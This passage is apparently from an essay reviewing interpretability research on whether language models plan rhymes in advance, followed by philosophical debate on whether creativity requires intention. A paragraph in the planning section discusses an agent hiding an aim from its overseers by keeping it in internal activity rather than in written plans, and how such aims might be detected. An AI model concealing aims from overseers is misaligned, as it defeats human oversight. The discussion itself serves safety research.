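steering pattern = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme).

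They then added the pattern at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Without this steering, for example, Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", the line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but worked less well in the models that were worst at rhyming. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

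To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the model had written the second line to lead up to its rhyme, it should often choose a word with that rhyme even without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models chose that rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with as few as 1 billion weights show latent planning.

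Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion about planning in couplets. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the model with 14 billion weights produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models didn't seem to choose the earlier words in the second line to lead up to that rhyme. With the features still changed, they were as likely to reach the new rhyme when continuing the beginning of the original second line as when continuing the beginning of the line written after the change.

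The circuits suggested that the models write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. In a few couplets, the largest models seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night", by representing "night" slightly in advance.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied 14 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion weights. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme from the activity at the line break. The probes did better on larger models, and did well on the largest in each family. Ma and Rui then patched activity between pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and recorded how often the second line rhymed with the other first line instead. The table shows the percentages for four of the models when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

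| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched the line break one layer at a time, the model produced the other rhyme at most 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word changed the rhyme up to about layer 30, and patching the line break changed it after that. Five attention heads seemed to carry the information from the last word to the line break. Patching the path through these heads produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, or 90% of the peak rate.

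The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of first lines, and the rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. This uncertainty matters little because the contrast with the other models is so large. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activity there had almost no effect.

### How far the studies conflict

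The studies largely agree on where models store the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also found that steering worked at the last word in every model but had a pronounced effect at the line break in only a few. Ma and Rui tested only one of those few, Gemma3 27B. A model that reads the rhyme directly from the last word doesn't need a second copy at the line break, so a negative result there doesn't show that the model fails to plan.

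A positive result at the last word of the first line doesn't show much planning either. If researchers change the activity at "wing" to resemble the activity for a word like "night", the model may continue as if the first line had ended in "night". But a model that improvised the second line and used the first only to pick the final word would also write the new rhyme, so the result shows just that the model uses the first line.

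The line break is better evidence because its token is the same in every poem, so any information about the rhyme there must come from earlier words. But that information may only be the required sound, such as "-ight", which rules out most words but doesn't select one. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words.

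The disagreement is over backward planning, which Ma and Rui didn't measure. Maar and colleagues found it in Qwen-3 models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little. But their tests were very different. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, and steering that strong could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so a small contribution could show up. But they only required the model to beat chance. If a rhyme normally appears 5% of the time and appears 15% of the time after lines written for it, the model passes, even though most of those lines don't lead to the rhyme.

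Topic could also explain part of Maar and colleagues' result. Poems whose first lines end in "-ight" are often about stars or darkness, and staying on that topic may make "night" likely in the second line without any planning. Steering partly controls for this, because the first line's topic stays the same while the rhyme changes. However, a steering pattern averaged over many "-ight" lines may also encode some of their topics.

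A better comparison would apply both tests to the same couplets and models, with first lines that cover the same topics for every rhyme. It would also record whether changing the planned word changes the start of the second line or only the last few words. If only the last few words change, the model is probably planning a phrase, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest.

### From a planned word to a lasting aim

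Ending the line with "rabbit" was a goal for Claude 3.5 Haiku in the minimal sense, because the model represented that outcome and chose words that led to it. But the line was only a few words long, and the prompt had asked for a rhyming couplet. The rhyme experiments did not test for a lasting aim, which would have to influence the model's choices after the poem was finished, and probably in other tasks too.

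Whether a model plans far ahead internally seems to depend heavily on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used a probe to predict a model's written reasoning from its internal activity. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five guesses included the correct one more than half the time. It could predict much further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning followed a regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that when models produced strings from an artificial grammar, their activity before answering was related mainly to the next few tokens, but when they had to find a path, it was also related to later ones. Neither finding shows that the models used this information to plan.

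An agent with a short internal horizon can still pursue a long task, because it can write a plan down and read it again later. People can read the plan too, so an agent hiding an aim from them would have to keep at least part of it in its internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen therefore see latent planning as relevant to scheming. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 but expect more in larger models. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage it, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes, such as writing "a" where it needed "an".

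A search for a hidden aim may have no single word, like "rabbit", to trace back from, so it would need a different starting point. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing which features caused it. If the same feature repeatedly contributed to an agent's decisions in unrelated tasks, and changing it redirected those decisions towards a different outcome, that would be much better evidence of a lasting aim than a planned rhyme is.

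## Whether creativity requires intention

A language model that plans a rhyme in advance may still not be creative, because many philosophers think that creativity requires intention. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, call this the intentional agency condition. By intentional agency they mean acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. The condition leads to a short argument:

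1. Only a being with intentional agency can be creative.
2. Language models don't have intentional agency.
3. Therefore, language models aren't creative.

Someone who accepts this argument can still admire the Jacobian counterexample. But the philosophers Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, think that calling even a product creative implies something about how it came about. If they are right, and that process must involve intention, the counterexample is creative only insofar as it came from Alpöge's intentions.

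### The case for the condition

Berys Gaut imagines someone who walks through a studio and knocks over some paints. They spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original painting. Gaut thinks this person wasn't creative, because the painting was pure luck.

Paul and Stokes argue from how people talk. Calling a sunset creative would seem like nonsense, even though a sunset can be new and beautiful. It would also be odd to call Picasso's *Guernica* creative but say that nobody is responsible for it. A religious believer might call a sunset creative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is because the believer thinks God made it. People also defend judgements of creativity by describing how the work was made. Asked why *White Light* is creative, an admirer will probably mention how Jackson Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor.

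Paul and Stokes imagine a world whose inhabitants make the equivalents of our paintings and tools by instinct. They think this world would contain no creativity. That depends on the details. If the inhabitants make the same few things over and over, as spiders spin webs, their work lacks novelty. But if they solve problems that none of them has met before, it isn't obvious that they are uncreative.

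Paul and Stokes explain these judgements by saying that "creative" is a term of praise. We praise people only for things they are responsible for, and on this view nobody is responsible for a result that came about by accident or without an agent. So a thing can be creative only if an agent's intentional actions produced it.

### Luck or lack of intention?

The person who spilled the paint did not intend to make a painting, but the process also lacked almost everything else that might matter. Nobody chose the colours or corrected a mistake, and nobody could do it again. Suppose instead that someone who has never painted throws a pot of paint at a canvas, hoping to make a masterpiece, and by a one-in-a-million chance succeeds. This person fulfilled an intention, but seems hardly more creative than the one who tripped. Luck therefore seems to undermine creativity even when the result is intended.

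Gaut can agree, because his account requires what he calls flair, which includes understanding, judgement and the ability to evaluate the work in progress, as well as a purpose. But then the spilled paint example doesn't show which of these is essential. Paul and Stokes themselves say that some of their arguments might support other conditions on the creative process equally well.

Cases that involve neither luck nor intention are more informative. Gaut denies that a tree with an elegant and distinctive canopy is creative, because a tree has no desires or beliefs. The canopy isn't a matter of luck, since the tree grows towards the light and would do so again. So if Gaut is right about the tree, avoiding luck isn't enough for creativity. But the tree follows much the same pattern of growth all its life, and its canopy differs from its neighbour's largely because the light and wind were different.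 It may fail to be creative for the same reason as Boden's sentence about deckchairs, which was new but required only the ordinary rules.

Evolution is a harder case for Gaut. It has no intentions, yet it produced wings, eyes and the bacterial immune system CRISPR. Mutations happen by chance, but selection keeps the ones that work, so a wing isn't a fluke like the spilled paint. Currie and Turner (2022) argue in *Creativity Without Agency* that evolution shares many characteristics of creative processes, and that little is lost by separating creativity from praiseworthiness. A defender of the condition can reply that "creative" is only a metaphor here, as when someone says that a river wants to reach the sea. That may be true, but the defender needs a reason other than evolution's lack of intentions, because whether creativity requires intention is the question in dispute.

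A language model's answer to a request isn't an accident either. If a user asks for a couplet about a carrot, a good model will produce one, and it can produce ten more. Sampling adds some chance, but training has made suitable couplets far more likely than unsuitable ones, and at a temperature of zero there is no random draw. The spilled paint example is therefore no reason to deny that the model is creative, and anyone who denies it needs another argument, such as the one from praise.

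### Does "creative" give credit?

If a language model isn't responsible for what it writes, the argument from praise would exclude it even if its output is no accident. But people don't always use favourable words to give credit. They call a face beautiful or a child bright without thinking that either has earned it. Pearson and colleagues suggest that "creative" similarly expresses approval. With people, this approval is usually praise, but with a language model it may just mean that we like its ability to produce new and valuable things. They accept exceptions, since people can call a torture device creative without approving of it.

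Paul and Stokes could answer that "creative" is more like "brave" than "bright", and that it is odd to call *Guernica* creative but deny that anyone is responsible for it. But it is almost as odd to call *Guernica* beautiful and deny this, because everyone knows that somebody painted it. A fairer test would use something without a responsible maker. "CRISPR is a creative solution to the problem of viruses, though nobody is responsible for it" sounds much less contradictory.

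### Songs that come unbidden

In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan (2026) uses the testimony of songwriters to challenge the claim that creativity requires intention. Paul Simon says that he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say, because otherwise the lines become predictable. Neil Young says that he stops writing as soon as he starts to think, and resumes when an idea comes out of nowhere.

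Their testimony is good evidence that a creative idea needn't begin as a conscious goal. It's weaker evidence that songwriting as a whole needs no intention, because Young sits down to write and deliberately stops when he starts to think. A sensible intention condition has to allow for unplanned ideas anyway. Gaut himself holds that people acting creatively can't know in advance exactly what they will make and how, so their intention must be vaguer, such as to write a good song.

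However, a user who asks a chatbot for a good song has that vague intention too. Some opponents of AI creativity conclude that the credit belongs to the people who design, train and prompt the model. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people can foresee what the model will produce. But Young couldn't foresee his songs either, so a lack of foresight can't be what disqualifies the user. A better reason to deny the user credit is that the user makes few of the choices. Someone who commissions a portrait intends it to be good, but the painter decides on the pose and colours. A user who types one line is like this patron, while one who rejects fifty drafts and rewrites the prompt each time has made many of the choices.

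To explain how output can be neither intended nor accidental, Langland-Hassan compares creative systems to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the notes harmonise. The guitar didn't intend this, but it's no accident, because someone tuned the strings. In the same way, genes and experience have tuned Neil Young, and training has tuned the neural network.

Pearson and colleagues object that a single good result could still be a fluke, and that a tuned system might produce the same thing over and over. The guitar illustrates the second problem, since it gives the same chord with every strum and nobody would call it creative.

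### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues therefore propose that being creative means having a creative ability. A system has this ability if its internal workings, which they call its functional organisation, are the main cause of its new and valuable output and would let it produce more without repeating itself or generating output at random. Intentions matter because they are evidence of this organisation. If a painter says what she is going to paint and then paints it, she probably didn't do it by luck.

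Other evidence includes repeated success, some unpredictability, a good explanation of the work afterwards, a design suited to the task, and adapting when something goes wrong. Pearson and colleagues consider none of these necessary. For example, Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but she planned it and overcame many obstacles, so we can infer that she could have written another.

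This account handles the spilled paint example without requiring intention, and it explains why people care about intentions. It also makes the variety of a model's output matter. A user who sees a model compare time to a river may infer that it has a creative ability, but that inference is much weaker if the model gives nearly everyone the same metaphor.

Some evidence that works for people is less reliable for models. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written, it said it had chosen an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB. Pearson and colleagues claim that human input continually changes the weights of many generative systems, making them less predictable. In most language models, the weights stay fixed during use, though random sampling still varies the output.

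A more serious problem is that the account is inconsistent about goals. Pearson and colleagues say that a creative system must work in a goal-directed way, which they equate with not working at random. But water running downhill is neither goal-directed nor random. They also want their account to fit the common view that evolution is creative, yet they describe evolution as blind. Evolution doesn't have creative ability if that ability requires a goal. If it requires only a nonrandom process, then a snow cloud comes close to qualifying, since it keeps producing new and beautiful crystals. Keeping the goal requirement seems better, but then whether a language model is creative depends partly on whether it has goals.

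The ability to be creative may also not be enough to make someone a creative person. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the view that a creative person must be disposed to use that ability when the occasion arises, so someone who never uses it, despite many chances, isn't creative. A chatbot uses its ability whenever a user gives it an occasion, but it doesn't normally start a poem by itself.

### Runco's "pseudo-creativity"

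In a review of the article *The Hard Problems of AI*, the psychologist Mark Runco (2025) argues that people often find problems for themselves out of interest, whereas AI generates hypotheses only when prompted. He adds that AI has no self to express and makes no mindful choices, such as exploring several options instead of taking the first. He suggests that "pseudo-creativity" may be the best name for its output.

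Runco compares AI to a submarine, which moves through water as a swimmer does but, he argues, doesn't swim, because it makes no decisions. He adds that a description of how a submarine moves wouldn't help him teach anyone to swim. This is a good reason for psychologists to study human creativity separately, especially if they want to teach it, but not to think that only human creativity is real. Aeroplanes fly, even though a description of a jet engine wouldn't help a young bird learn to fly.

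The label "pseudo-creativity" also fits badly. Runco says that pseudo-creative things may be original but lack effectiveness, yet the Jacobian counterexample was effective because it disproved the conjecture. Models that reason in writing can also explore several options before they answer. Runco could reply that they don't do so mindfully, but his objection would then depend on whether they have minds, and he couldn't support it by saying that they fail to consider alternatives.

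Other writers disagree about which human quality AI lacks. Brainard (2025) argues in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that AI models lack both agency and curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue things like knowledge. Gaut denies that AI has flair, partly because he thinks it doesn't understand what it is doing. Helliwell (2026) replies in *Can AI Create with Flair?* that AI can have flair if flair requires only skill, not understanding.

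### What people call creative

The case for requiring intention relies heavily on how people use the word "creative", so Pearson and colleagues looked for evidence that this use is changing. They compared how often "creative AI" appeared with how often "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" did, in Google's collection of digitised books and in a large collection of online news. Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in books from about 2017, and it also rose recently in the news collection.

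Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase also occurs in denials, such as "there is no such thing as creative AI", and in neutral discussions. It can also mean AI for creative work, just as "creative software" means software for designers. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the growth in writing about AI. If one in 10,000 mentions of AI is "creative AI" and writers start mentioning AI ten times as often, the phrase becomes ten times as common even if nobody has become more willing to call AI creative.

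The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they show almost nothing about how people describe current chatbots. The counts are therefore weak evidence of a change in the concept. Pearson and colleagues have better evidence from philosophers who call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions. These philosophers have clearly considered the requirement of intention and rejected it, but the views of a few philosophers can't show what most people think.

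Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, suggest a more direct test. They present some images as the work of a rising artist, then reveal that the artist is a computer program. They expect readers to still find the images beautiful or intriguing but to be reluctant to call the program creative. They report no data to test this. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, in which people rated artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to go together. That result fits both the intentional agency condition and the view that apparent intentions are merely evidence of creativity.

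Researchers could test these views by showing people the same picture with different accounts of its origin. They could say that it was an accident, that a program without intentions made it and can reliably make other good pictures, or that a person planned it. If people called the picture creative as readily in the second case as in the third, that would be evidence that the ordinary use of "creative" doesn't require intention.

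### Must an intention be conscious?

The premise that language models lack intentional agency is most plausible if intentions must be conscious. Franceschelli and Musolesi defend it on the grounds that a state is intentional only if one could, at least in principle, think or experience it consciously, and that current AI isn't conscious. Langland-Hassan asks how anyone knows that current AI isn't conscious. Asking the models doesn't help, because developers train some chatbots to deny being conscious, and a model that claimed to be conscious could have learned to do so from human writing.

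Experiments on planning also don't help determine whether a model has intentions if intention requires experience. The activity that represented "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku could have steered the line of verse, and an agent's written plan could steer its actions, whether or not the model experienced anything.

This evidence is relevant if intentions needn't be conscious. An intention could then be a representation or a disposition, like a goal. On that view, an agent that makes a plan, notices that a step has failed and tries another way meets at least some of the requirements for having an intention. The premise that models lack intentions is then doubtful, at least for some models and tasks.

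The original argument works only if "intentional agency" means the same thing in both premises, and this is hard to arrange:

| Kind of intention | Does creativity require it? | Do language models lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Doubtful | Plausible, but there is no accepted test |
| Not necessarily conscious | More plausible | Doubtful for agents that plan and revise |

Defenders of the conscious version can point out that even Neil Young consciously decides to sit down and write, but that doesn't show that the decision has to be conscious for the song to be creative. The spilled paint doesn't show it either, because the person who knocked it over was conscious throughout, but the painting had no connection to that person's goals.

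Another way to defend the second premise is to require that the goal be the system's own. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, note that creative programs generally can't explain why they create without referring to their designer's goals and values. But an artist can adopt the goal of a patron, a director or an editor and still be creative. Langland-Hassan compares a model that tries to satisfy a prompt with such an artist.

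Dropping the requirement of consciousness also means that two models could write equally good lines while only one was creative. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme in the carrot couplet, and Gemma-2-2B apparently didn't. Gemma might still have had a vaguer aim, such as completing the couplet.
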